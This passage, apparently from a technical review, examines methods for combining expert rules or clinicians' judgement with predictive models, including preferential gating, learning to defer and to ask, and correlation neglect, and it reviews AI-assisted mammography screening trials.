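The logarithm gives the smallest weights the most influence. Raising a weight from 0.1 to 0.2 improves the training objective as much as raising one from 0.5 to 1. Training therefore doesn't quite maximise the number of cases that the rules decide. For two patients, weights of 0.45 and 0.45 score better than weights of 0.9 and 0.1, although with a cut-off of 0.5 the rules would decide neither case with the first pair of weights and one case with the second.

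### What a 10% margin allows

Suppose a rule is right for 80% of patients and the model can only guess, giving each answer 50%. The loss is lowest when the blended prediction gives the rule's answer a probability of 80%, which takes a weight of 0.6 on the rule (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). The average loss is then 0.50 per patient. A 10% margin allows a loss of up to 0.55, so the weight on the rule can rise to about 0.81.

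The system gives every patient the same yes-or-no answer as before, so the preference for the rule hasn't changed its accuracy. But its calibration is worse, because it now states the rule's answer with 90% confidence when the rule is right only 80% of the time. Retraining the model can hide even this miscalibration. If the model learned to contradict the rule for all these patients, a weight of 0.8 on the rule would bring the blend back to 80%, as a weight of 0.6 did with a guessing model. A higher average weight on the rules therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they have more influence on the predictions.

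The 10% limit is also looser than it sounds when outcomes are hard to predict. If half of all patients respond to a drug, a forecast of 50% for everyone has a loss of 0.69 per patient. The limit would let a model's loss rise from 0.62 to 0.68, erasing most of its advantage over that forecast. Pradier and colleagues acknowledge that no value of ε corresponds directly to a level of performance, though they got similar results for values between 0.01 and 0.2. A designer should check accuracy and calibration on new cases after training rather than rely on the limit.

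### Two ways to train the gate

The first method folds the limit into the objective, by minimising

−t Σ ln ρ(x) − ln((1 + ε) L* − L).

The second term grows without bound as L approaches the limit, so it acts as a barrier. It also rewards a lower loss even when L is well inside the limit. The constant t, which was 5 in the experiments, sets how much the rules' weight counts relative to that reward.

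The other method, projected gradient, alternates between small changes to the model that lower the loss and small changes to the gate that make it use the rules more. If a change to the gate breaks the limit, the algorithm moves the gate to the nearest setting within the limit. Pradier and colleagues describe the gate and the model as two players in a game, and the method aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing alone.

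Their proof that the system achieves this treats the loss as a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the gate's settings, which is not true of blended predictions. For a patient where the rule is right and the model gives the right answer a 50% probability, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0 as the gate's total score rises, levelling off at both ends, which no convex curve does. In practice, the remedy is to train the system several times from different starting points, which Pradier and colleagues recommend anyway because mixtures of experts often settle into different solutions.

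### Predicting whether HIV treatment will work

The larger of their two studies used records of 36,780 patients from the EuResist database, all of whom had already received at least three treatments. The task was to use 384 features, including mutations in the virus, to predict whether a new treatment would suppress the virus for at least 40 days. The smaller study, on drugs for depression, had 3,865 patients.

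The table reports AUC, the probability that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The expert share here is the gate's average weight on the rules, not a count of cases.

| System | HIV: AUC | HIV: expert share | Depression: AUC | Depression: expert share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.64 | 0% | 0.70 | 0% |
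| Learning to defer (Madras and colleagues) | 0.71 | 54% | not available | not available |
| Learning to defer (Mozannar and Sontag) | 0.66 | 57% | not available | not available |
| Mixture without a preference | 0.69 | 53% | 0.71 | 31% |
| Preferential, barrier method | 0.74 | 62% | 0.72 | 48% |
| Preferential, projected gradient | 0.74 | 63% | 0.72 | 45% |

In the HIV study, the preferential system relied more on the rules and also predicted better, which is odd for a system with an extra constraint. The plain mixture could have chosen any gate, including the preferential system's, so if training had found the true minimum, no other solution could have had a lower loss on the training data. Perhaps the first stage stopped at a poor solution and the second stage's extra training improved it. Or perhaps relying on fixed rules reduced overfitting, which would improve predictions only for new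 patients. Giving the plain mixture the same amount of extra training, without the preference, would help to distinguish these explanations.

The advantage also depended on how many cases the rules decided. When a cut-off turned each weight into a choice between rule and model, the preferential system was more accurate than the plain mixture at various shares of cases decided by expert rules, but all the methods were about equally accurate when the rules decided 60% of cases.

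Pradier and colleagues do not list the HIV rules. They mention guidelines on first- and second-line therapy, which may not suit patients who have already had three treatments. The combination beat the model alone, 0.74 to 0.64, but they give no result for the rules alone. The combination may therefore not have beaten the rules, so the study can't establish complementarity.

The rule function uses only the recorded data, so it has no residual expertise in the audit's sense. A flexible enough model trained on data from enough patients could learn everything in the rules. The rules helped a logistic regression, which is a simple model, and a stronger model might gain less from them.

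The gate's weights were meant to show when the rules are worth following. The preferential gate relied more on the rules for patients who had more CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV attacks), took their drugs reliably or had received more earlier treatments, and less on them for patients with a high viral load. Pradier and colleagues suggest that human judgement is preferable for patients with complications such as lipodystrophy, a change in how the body stores fat. But the weight on lipodystrophy was 0.0012, give or take 0.007 over ten training runs, so even its sign was uncertain. The weight on the number of earlier treatments was much more stable, at 0.0150, give or take 0.001.

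The plain mixture's gate relied mainly on other features, such as the count of CD8 cells, another kind of immune cell. A list of weights therefore describes one trained system, and a hospital should be cautious about treating it as a finding about HIV guidelines. The readable gate is still useful to an auditor. For example, it gave the rules slightly less weight for Black patients, which a hospital would want to know before using the system.

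### Predicting antipsychotic prescriptions

In the depression study, the task was to predict whether a clinician prescribed an antipsychotic, a drug that psychiatrists sometimes add to antidepressants. The two stated rules are to predict a prescription if the patient has anxiety or insomnia, and to predict none if the patient is overweight. They conflict for an overweight patient with insomnia, and neither applies to a patient with none of these conditions.

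The preference raised the expert share from 31% to as much as 48%, while the AUC hardly changed. This is what the method is designed to do, and it shows more clearly here than in the HIV result. But the AUC measured how well the system predicted what clinicians prescribed, not how patients fared, so a system could get an AUC of 1 by perfectly imitating bad prescribing.

*Choosing the right treatment* has the same limitation. Its model combines clinicians' knowledge with past data to rank four mental disorders for treatment. The disorder that therapists treated was in the model's top two in 90.1% of cases, compared with 50% for random ranking. The model clearly learned something about therapists' choices, but this result doesn't show whether those choices were the best ones.

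On their own, the depression rules predicted prescriptions with 49.87% accuracy, about as well as a coin toss. They may still be good advice that clinicians ignored half the time, but their low accuracy makes a 48% expert share harder to interpret. Some of that weight presumably went to patients whom the rules fitted, but the model may also have offset the rules where they were wrong, as in the 80% example.

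Both gates relied more on the rules when a patient's record had fewer codes for hospital care and psychiatric examinations. This fits the earlier observation that rules help most where data are sparse, and a fallback rule would often use them there too. The studies did not include a fallback rule with the same expert share, so it is unclear whether the gates found anything that a simple confidence threshold would have missed.

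The preferential gate also leaned towards the rules for patients with type II diabetes or high blood pressure. Many antipsychotics cause weight gain, so a rule against giving them to overweight patients might sensibly extend to people with these conditions. Pradier and colleagues suggest using the gate to find such refinements for experts to consider.

### Finding the cases on which experts agree

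Many organisations have years of recorded decisions but no written rules. Pradier and colleagues suggest training a classifier to imitate the decisions and using it as the rule function. The classifier would copy the experts even on cases where they contradict one another. De-Arteaga and colleagues offer a way to learn from experts only where they are consistent, even though most records contain just one expert's decision per case.

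The method begins with a model that predicts the expert's decision from the recorded data. If the model assigns at least a 95% probability to a call worker investigating a certain kind of call, workers have nearly always investigated similar calls in the past.

Near-certainty can also come from one person's habits. If a single call worker handles every report from one school and always sends a social worker, the model's predictions for those reports will be just as close to certain. De-Arteaga and colleagues check for this with influence functions, which approximate how much a trained model's prediction would change if one training record counted slightly more. Adding up the influence of each worker's records shows whose decisions most affected a prediction. A case counts as consistent only if the influence is spread over several workers and mostly moves the prediction in the same direction.

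The last step, label amalgamation, trains the final model on the expert's decision if the experts appear consistent on a case, and on the recorded outcome otherwise. This method did best in the emergency-department simulation in the previous section. De-Arteaga and colleagues also applied it to 46,544 calls to a child welfare hotline and concluded that it predicted better than learning from outcomes or decisions alone. The simulation is the better test because nobody knows which families in the real calls needed a visit.

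When all the staff in the simulation shared the same bias, the amalgamated model's AUC dropped to 0.602, compared with 0.795 for the model trained on hospitalisations. The method discards the recorded outcomes for the cases on which the staff agree, and those outcomes were the only evidence in the data that could have exposed their mistake.

An organisation can limit the damage by letting expert agreement change labels in one direction only. In an emergency department, consistent decisions by the staff could add patients to the priority group but not remove those who went on to need a hospital bed. This protects against neglect of a group of patients, but not against a habit of giving a group priority it doesn't need.

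A preferential gate could also use the estimate of consistency. The imitation of past experts could return "not applicable" wherever they seem to disagree, so that the gate could favour them only on well-understood cases. But an imitation has only the recorded data, so where experts are valuable for what they learn by asking questions, the organisation needs the experts themselves.

### Readable rules with a guaranteed share

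Other systems give a similar preference to rules learned from data. These rules contain no human expertise, so the purpose is to let people inspect as many decisions as possible. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) describes Hybrid Rule Sets, in which one set of rules identifies positive cases, another identifies negative cases, and a black-box model, too complex for people to follow, decides the rest. The training objective rewards accuracy, simple rules and high "transparency", the term researchers in this area use for the percentage of cases decided by rules. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) uses the same approach with both rules and linear models.

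Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, point out that the random search in earlier methods made it hard to reach a chosen percentage reliably. Their own method, HybridCORELS, takes a minimum percentage as a fixed requirement. For N training cases, it then finds the list of rules that minimises

(errors / N) + λ × (number of rules) + β × (fraction of cases left to the black box).

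They set β so low that leaving every case to the black box would be penalized at most half as much as one error or one extra rule. Beyond the required minimum, the preference for rules therefore only breaks ties between lists that are equally accurate and equally short. This is close to an expert-first rule with no margin.

The choice between this design and that of Pradier and colleagues depends on whether the organisation has to guarantee the share of decisions made by rules or the level of performance. A bank that must give readable reasons for 80% of its loan decisions needs to set a minimum share and accept the resulting accuracy. If a hospital will tolerate only a small loss of performance, it needs to set a limit on that loss and let the rules handle whatever share of cases the limit allows.

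HybridCORELS can learn rules to work alongside an existing black box, and the rules can correct some of its mistakes. It can also learn the rules first and then train the black box mainly on the cases the rules don't decide. In one setting, a mistake on those cases counted about 2.7 times as much as a mistake elsewhere. In an experiment where rules had to decide at least 95% of cases, this specialised training raised the black box's accuracy on the remaining cases by up to 2.27 percentage points.

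On data sets about reoffending, income and employment, Ferry and colleagues found that the combined system was as accurate as a black box alone, and sometimes more so. They explain how this is possible using a grid of 36 squares, which a model must each colour in one of two ways. A complex model can produce any of 2³⁶ patterns, or about 69 billion. If a simple model takes over the middle of the grid and colours it in four large blocks, only 2²⁴ patterns remain, or about 17 million. When the true pattern has those blocks, the combination needs less data to find it. Reduced overfitting of this kind may be one reason the preferential system did well on HIV. Ferry and colleagues caution that the theory can't be used to work out what percentage is best in practice, so a designer has to try several.

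### Staying close to what clinicians already do

Treatment decisions add another problem, because records show only what happened under the treatment each patient received. Preferring the experts' choices helps here, because a new policy that is closer to current practice can be evaluated on more past patients.

Suppose that a policy makes five treatment decisions for each patient. If clinicians choose the recommended treatment 70% of the time at every decision, independently, then about 17% of past patients will have received it all five times, which is about 260 patients in a database of 1,565. If clinicians choose it only 20% of the time, the proportion falls to 0.03%, which is most likely one patient or none.

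In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025) therefore build policies from the treatments that clinicians choose most often. They fit a decision tree that predicts the clinician's choice, which sorts patients into readable groups with similar treatment patterns. The simplest policy gives everyone in a group the most common treatment. A less strict policy uses the k most common treatments, in proportion to how often clinicians choose them. If clinicians give drug A to 50% of a group, drug B to 30% and drug C to 20%, then with k = 2 the policy gives A to 62.5% and B to 37.5%. A third policy picks whichever of the k treatments had the best average outcome in that group, so it can depart from the most common choice but can't introduce a treatment that clinicians rarely use.

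Patients with chronic diseases often stay on the same drug, so a single tree would mostly learn to predict the current drug. Matsson and colleagues avoid this by using one tree to predict whether the clinician will change the treatment and another to predict the new treatment.

They tested the approach on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and on patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On average, their policies had higher estimated values than current practice. The estimates for policies from reinforcement learning were too variable to be very useful. Reinforcement learning searches for the actions with the best long-run results, and its policies can differ greatly from what clinicians do.

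These estimates assume that the records contain every factor that affected both the treatment and the outcome. That assumption fails when clinicians have residual expertise, as they do in the audit. If they give drug A to patients who look frail in ways nobody recorded, drug A will appear worse than it is. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) therefore treats good results on past records as early evidence, which can identify promising treatments and rule out poorly supported policies but can't show clinical improvement.

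Antibiotics are easier to study because a laboratory can test which drugs would have worked against a patient's infection, including drugs the doctor did not prescribe. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) uses such data to train a policy that can leave the choice to the doctor. As the share of cases left to doctors rose from 45% to 85%, the policy increasingly kept only the cases where doctors did worst. On the cases it kept, its reduction in ineffective prescriptions grew from 2.0% to 3.1%, and its reduction in second-line antibiotic use from 20% to 29%.

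But the policy was then choosing for only 15 of every 100 patients, instead of 55. If the reductions are percentage points, it prevented about 1.1 ineffective prescriptions per 100 patients when it chose for 55 of them, and about 0.5 when it chose for 15. A hospital that judged the policy only on the cases it decided would have seen better results even though the total benefit fell by more than half.

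## Merge the expert's knowledge with the model's

Most of the systems described so far let either the expert or the model decide each case. This loses nothing if one has all the information the other has, but if each has relevant information the other lacks, even the best referral rule leaves much of their combined information unused.

### Two facts and four outcomes

In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) show the problem with an example in which two yes-or-no facts determine which of four outcomes is right. They suggest that the model's fact might come from vital signs and the expert's from the patient's spoken history. Suppose the four outcomes are equally common illnesses.

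| | Has not travelled | Has travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Normal vital signs | Illness A | Illness B |
| Abnormal vital signs | Illness C | Illness D |

The model has only the vital signs. If they are abnormal, it must guess between C and D, so it is right half the time. The expert knows only whether the patient has travelled and is also right half the time. A referral rule based on the vital signs therefore leaves average accuracy at 50%, whichever cases it refers. If the model and the expert each guess at random between the illnesses they cannot rule out, both are wrong on a quarter of cases, so even the ideal chooser is right only 75% of the time. A predictor that has both the vital signs and the travel history is always right.

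The expert doesn't even have to say whether the patient has travelled. If the expert answers "B" for a patient with abnormal vital signs, that answer must be wrong. But the expert only answers "B" for patients who have travelled, so the right answer is D. The expert's answer and the vital signs are therefore enough to determine the right answer in every case, even though the expert is wrong half the time.

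In the example, merging helps only because the physician cannot interpret the vital signs as well as the model can. If she could, she would always be right, and sending her every case would work as well as merging. Merging helps most when neither the expert nor the model can easily take in the other's information, for instance because the model's signal comes from thousands of measurements and the expert's from a conversation.

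### Learning when to ask

Pugnana and colleagues' method, learning to ask, uses two predictive models: a standard model that uses only the recorded data, and an enriched model that also uses the expert's input. This input can be an opinion, a statement of how sure the expert is, an extra test result or a written report. Learning to defer is the special case in which the enriched model just repeats the expert's opinion.

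The system must decide whether to ask before it has the expert's input. As before, let m(x) be the probability that the standard model is right on a case with recorded data x. Let a(x) be the probability that the enriched model will be right, averaged over the inputs the expert might give. Pugnana and colleagues derived the best rule for a limited number of questions, which for accuracy is

ask if a(x) − m(x) > τ.

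This is the comparison rule with a(x) in place of the expert's own accuracy, and the designer again sets the threshold, τ, to fit the expert's available time. With this change, the system can refer very different cases. In group C of the earlier worked example, the model was right on 70% of 200 cases and the expert on 60%, so referring them reduced accuracy. The comparison rule would therefore leave them all to the model. Suppose the expert is sure about a quarter of these cases and right on 90% of those, but guesses between two answers on the rest, getting half right. The expert's overall accuracy is still 60%. If the model is right 70% of the time on both kinds of case, a system that follows the expert when the expert is sure and the model otherwise gets 75% right, or 10 more cases than the model alone.

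The gain depends on the expert saying when they are sure. If there are two possible answers and the expert has a 60% chance of being right on every case, a bare yes or no gives no reason to overrule a model that is right 70% of the time.

The experiments with chest X-rays had a similar result. Pugnana and colleagues used about 4,400 images, each read by at least three physicians for four conditions, and simulated an expert from these readings. The task was to decide whether an image was free of all four conditions. When the expert's input was only "healthy" or "not healthy", learning to ask did about as well as learning to defer, and barely better than the expert alone. When the input was the share of physicians who had reported each condition, learning to ask was up to about 5% more accurate than learning to defer.

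The system reached that peak when it asked for expert input on about 90% of the images, and it beat both the expert and the model only when it asked about at least 95%. The richer input pooled several physicians' opinions, whereas the yes-or-no answer imitated a single reader, so some of the gain probably came from having more readers.

On artificial data, the simulated expert used two of four features and the model used the other two. Learning to ask clearly beat learning to defer once it could query the expert on more than half of the cases. With fewer queries, the order of training mattered. One version trained the enriched model first and then relied on it too heavily, which left the standard model undertrained. This version did worse than learning to defer when it could query the expert on no more than 30% of cases. On the X-rays, penalizing each query a fifth as much as a mistake during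 training raised this version's accuracy by up to about 16%, in a test where it queried the expert on only a tenth of the images. A designer with little expert time should therefore add such a penalty or train the two models together.

### Reliability and shared errors

Combining opinions well requires estimating how reliable the expert and the model are and how much their errors overlap. The arithmetic is simplest for numerical estimates. If two unbiased estimates have the same typical error, and their errors have correlation ρ, averaging them multiplies the typical error by √((1 + ρ)/2). This reduces the error by 29% if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), by 16% if ρ is 0.4, and by only 8% if ρ is 0.7. If one estimate's typical error is twice the other's and ρ is 0.5, the best weight for the worse estimate is zero.

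*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured this overlap for image recognition. In the study, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and five neural networks classified the same images. The paper's statistical model assumes that each classifier, human or network, has an underlying score for every category. From images with known answers, it estimates how well each classifier's scores pick out the right category and how strongly the two classifiers' scores are correlated. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each category for a new image.

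The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, but about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person could therefore gain more from a network than from a second person, even if the network was less accurate than people. However, a mixed pair beat both two people and two networks only if the person and the network were about equally accurate. This compares pairs with pairs, so it is a different test from complementarity as defined here. The networks were also much older than today's, so anyone planning to merge opinions should measure the correlation again.

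The study also shows the value of asking people how sure they are. For the most distorted images, combining only the person's and the network's answers gave an accuracy of 63.6%, and adding the person's confidence rating raised it to 68.6%. Adding the network's probabilities and a correction for the habitual mistakes of both raised it further, to 74.8%. The gains were smaller for the least distorted images, where the three accuracies were 89.5%, 90.3% and 93.3%.

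### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives an example of how much combining two opinions can help. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A physician and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag multiplies the odds of disease by 70, which raises the probability to only 6.5%. If the two flags are independent, the second also multiplies the odds by 70, and the probability rises to 83.1%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 50%, it takes both flags to justify it.

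If both flags come from the same shadow on the same scan, the second adds no information and the probability is still 6.5%, but anyone who treats the flags as independent will calculate 83.1%. Even partial overlap makes the second flag much less informative. If the AI also flags half of the healthy patients whom the physician wrongly flagged, and 85% of the ill patients whom the physician rightly flagged, the second flag multiplies the odds by only 1.7. The probability is then about 11%, even though the physician and the AI are each as accurate as before.

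This mistake is called correlation neglect, and people often make it in experiments. The paper models a person who makes it when using an AI's advice to estimate a quantity. Whether the advice helps depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The advice always helps if the overlap is below one half. Above that, advice from a weak AI does harm, because the person counts the shared evidence twice and learns little that is new.

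For example, suppose the overlap is 60% and the person's own information is as precise as the background knowledge everyone starts with, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. Advice from an AI less than 0.4 times as precise as the person makes the person's estimates worse. Between 0.4 and about 1.2 times, the person with advice does better than either alone. Above about 1.2 times, the AI does better without the person. If the overlap exceeds 75%, the pair is never the best option. All of these losses come from weighting the advice incorrectly, because correctly weighted advice would never harm the person's estimates. The paper recommends training AI systems to predict what people miss, and training people to recognise when advice repeats what they already know.

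An organisation can check for shared false alarms fairly easily, even if its records contain hardly any patients with the disease. Among 10,000 healthy patients in the example, independent flags would coincide about once, and partly shared ones about 50 times.

### Why calibration is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a fixed rule for combining the stated probabilities of calibrated parties, such as trusting whoever is more confident, can get fewer answers right than the least accurate party would alone. The result applies to yes-or-no questions. It holds in some situations for every fixed rule that turns the probabilities into an answer, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

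The table shows such a situation with 18 invented patients, based on the construction in their proof.

| Patients | Truth | Model's probability of illness | Expert's probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Ill | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | Healthy | 75% | 33% |
| 1 | Ill | 100% | 33% |
| 6 | Ill | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | Healthy | 33% | 75% |
| 1 | Ill | 33% | 100% |

Both parties are calibrated. For instance, the model gives eight patients a 75% probability of being ill, and six of them are. Each party alone gets 15 of the 18 patients right. Trusting whichever party is more confident gets only 14 right, because all four healthy patients are called ill. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same answers. Yet past records would show that patients given 75% by one party and 33% by the other were always healthy, and a rule that used this would get all 18 right. Calibration describes how often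 each party is right at a given level of confidence, but not how often it is right when the other party disagrees.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every possible situation, but it doesn't imply that averaging will fail in a particular hospital. Peng and colleagues point to two conditions that make merging work: independent errors, and records of both parties' predictions alongside the outcomes. They favour using records because nobody can ensure that a person and a model err independently. Learning to defer and the audit's search for indistinguishable groups both use such records.

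In one safe arrangement, which needs no such records, one party decides every case and the other may overrule it only when certain. For a calibrated party, certainty means never being wrong, so even 95% confidence is not enough. People who say they are certain are sometimes wrong, so in practice an organisation should check how often overrides were right. The theorem covers only accuracy on yes-or-no questions. If the score is instead the squared error of a stated probability, averaging the two parties' probabilities always does at least as well as the weaker party. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two possible answers.

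### Pricing houses with and without a photograph

Hemmer and colleagues tested whether people could merge their own information with a model's. The model predicted the listing prices of houses from the street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. For each of 15 houses, participants recruited online estimated the price, saw the model's prediction and its range of uncertainty, and then gave a final figure. Of the 101 people in the analysis, 48 also saw a photograph of each house, which the model never received.

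| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with the model's prediction | $160,095 | $148,009 |

With the photograph, people using the model's prediction did significantly better than the model alone, so the pair achieved complementarity even though people on their own were much less accurate than the model. Without the photograph, the small improvement over the model could have been due to chance.

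Participants still missed most of the possible gain. With the photograph, always choosing the closer of the two estimates would have cut the model's average error by $61,970. Participants achieved 45% of that gain, compared with 34% of a smaller possible gain without the photograph. But they also lost a net $12,789, mainly by moving away from model predictions that were better than their own, leaving an overall gain of $15,071. The study used only 15 houses, so the comparison with the model might differ for other houses. A model that can process images could also have used the photograph.

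In a second experiment, Hemmer and colleagues gave people and the model the same distorted photographs to classify but varied how much their mistakes overlapped. They trained one network normally and a second, complementary network to do well on images that people found hard. On the 15 images in the experiment, both networks were wrong 26.7% of the time and people alone about 30%. People were wrong 24.7% of the time with help from the ordinary network, but only 14.6% with help from the complementary one. But the researchers had chosen images on which the two networks were equally accurate. On the full set of test images, the complementary network was wrong 33.8% of the time and the ordinary one 26.7%, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would do better with the complementary network overall.

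### When to merge and when to assign

How much expert time a question takes depends on what is asked. If a physician needs ten minutes to review a patient but 20 seconds to find out whether the patient takes blood thinners, she can complete 6 full reviews or give 180 answers in an hour. Merging is attractive when a short answer contains most of what the expert would add. Learning to ask determines when to consult the expert, but someone has to choose the question in advance.

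A system that asks an expert also doesn't have to adopt the answer. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies systems that pay for an expert's answer and learn to correct it. Because the system can correct answers, some questions could be worth asking even when the expert is often wrong, as with the traveller's illness.

Merging needs more data than assigning. To assign cases, an organisation can measure the expert's and the model's accuracy separately, even on different patients from the same group. To merge opinions, it needs both parties' judgements on the same patients, and the outcomes. The expert must also have given an opinion before seeing the model's. Otherwise the expert's opinion already includes the model's, and the formula will count the model's twice. A new version of the model may make different mistakes, so the organisation has to re-estimate their overlap with the expert's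 after each update. With only a few dozen shared cases, assigning each group of cases to the better party is usually safer.

Merging also makes it harder to settle who is responsible for a decision. When a case goes to a physician, she can answer for what she decides. When a formula merges her opinion with the model's, she may report no tumour and later find that the patient had surgery because the combined prediction was positive. She can answer for the care she took over her opinion, but the hospital has to answer for the formula. If the hospital wants a named person to make every decision, it can let her do the merging, as the participants did with house prices. She may then double-count evidence that she and the model both used, though showing her what the model used would help her avoid that. Either way, the hospital should keep her original opinion on file to show what she advised and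 to re-estimate the formula later.

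## Evidence from medicine and other expert work

A hospital relies on a physician to give a model's judgement the right weight when she combines it with her own, and to judge as well as past records suggest when cases are referred to her. Researchers have tested these assumptions in studies where the model refers cases to people, advises them on every case, or works separately from them. These designs measure different things, because a doctor who ignores good advice may still do well on the cases a model refers to her.

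### Referral replayed on old mammograms

Most organised breast-screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains. If they disagree or both see something suspicious, a further discussion usually settles whether to call the woman back for tests. Fewer than 1 in 100 women screened have cancer, so most of the work is confirming that women don't have it.

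Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the fallback rule on past examinations. Their AI decided the examinations where its confidence was high and referred the rest to a radiologist. The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. In the simulated partnership, it decided about 63% of examinations. Compared with the radiologist alone, the pair raised the share of cancers detected by 2.6 percentage points and the share of healthy women correctly cleared by 1.0 point. A model that is less accurate overall can therefore still help if it decides only the cases where its confidence is high.

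A year later, Dvijotham and colleagues tested a form of the comparison rule in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. Their system uses past cases to estimate whether the AI or the clinicians were right more often at each level of the AI's score. It refers a new case to clinicians if the AI's score is in a range where clinicians did better. On British screening records, the system produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading for the same rate of missed cancers, with 66% less work for clinicians.

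Both studies reused decisions that radiologists had made without AI. They could measure missed cancers, false alarms and workload, but not whether radiologists would behave differently once AI was choosing their cases.

### Screening trials with real patients

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women to ordinary double reading of their mammograms or to screening in which an AI decided how many radiologists read each one. The AI sent about 90% of examinations to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, who could also see its marks on the image. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, gives interim results for 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and 1.5% of women in each group had false alarms. Blackstone (2026) reports in *AI Reads First* that radiologists with AI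 found 29% more cancers in the full trial of 105,934 women, again without more false alarms.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always a benefit. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear result and the next screening, are a better measure of what the readers missed. In their 2026 report on MASAI, Gommers and colleagues counted 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 18%. Removing most of the second readings therefore did not cause many more cancers to be missed.

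Three other studies tested different arrangements. In ScreenTrustCAD, also in Sweden, AI served as a second or third reader of mammograms that two radiologists also read. In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists chose when to use a viewer that tagged some examinations as normal and warned them if they were about to clear a suspicious one. Denmark's national programme compared results before and after it introduced AI and cut many examinations to a single reading. The table combines figures from two reviews, *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

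| Study | Rule | Cancers found with AI | Without AI | Change in reading work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, interim (randomised) | Fallback, for the second reader only | 6.1 per 1,000 | 5.1 per 1,000 | −44.3% |
| ScreenTrustCAD (same women, read each way) | Merging | 261 in total | 250 in total | One radiologist instead of two |
| PRAIM (radiologists chose when to use AI) | Merging, by the radiologist | 6.7 per 1,000 | 5.7 per 1,000 | Not measured against a control group |
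| Denmark (before and after) | Fallback, for the second reader only | 8.2 per 1,000 | 7.0 per 1,000 | −33.5% |

The Danish comparison is the easiest to doubt because equipment, staff and patients can change between two periods. In PRAIM, the examinations radiologists read with the AI may have differed from those they read without it. MASAI avoids both problems because it was randomised.

The ScreenTrustCAD study by Dembrower and colleagues comes closest to testing complementarity. The AI alone would have detected 246 cancers, two radiologists 250, one radiologist with the AI 261, and two radiologists with the AI 269. The AI and the radiologists evidently missed different cancers. Adding a second radiologist to one radiologist and the AI found eight more cancers but required another reading for every woman.

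None of these trials let the AI clear a mammogram without a radiologist seeing it, so none fully tested the fallback rule. The next large trial, England's EDITH, won't either, because it uses merging, with a radiologist still reading every mammogram. The £10 million trial began in November 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It will invite nearly 700,000 women, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has started. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that software replaces the second reader at 30 sites.

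### What radiologists add to mammograms an AI would clear

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* estimates what would have happened in the PRAIM study if radiologists had not read the 56.7% of examinations that the AI tagged as normal. The detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with about 17.6% higher when radiologists read every examination. The number of women called back would have been 15.0% lower than without AI, compared with about 2% lower in practice.

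For every 20,000 women screened, reading the tagged examinations therefore led to almost 100 callbacks but found only about one extra cancer. Across all the screening with AI, there were fewer than six callbacks for each cancer found.

The tag may have caused some of this. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal, 30 seconds on one without a tag and 99 seconds on one with a warning from the system. The radiologists may have overlooked cancers they would have noticed without the normal tag, which would be a form of over-reliance. The study can't distinguish over-reliance from a sensible decision to spend less time on easy images.

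Norwegian records don't have this problem because the radiologists never saw the AI's scores. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied an AI to examinations from 2004 to 2021. The 70% with the lowest scores contained only 107 of the 5,977 cancers that screening had detected, or one per 6,650 examinations, compared with one per 52 in the other 30%. The German radiologists averaged 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on others. At those speeds, two Norwegian readers would together spend about 144 hours per cancer in the low-scoring group and two hours per cancer in the rest.

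The radiologists also missed cancers in the low-scoring group, where another 625 women later had interval cancers, although some of these may not have been visible at screening. The 3% of examinations that the AI scored as most suspicious included 344 interval cancers. A programme that stopped reading the low-scoring group and used the time to investigate the top 3% more closely would miss up to 107 cancers and might find as many as 344 more. It would find fewer if further tests could not have detected some of those cancers so early.

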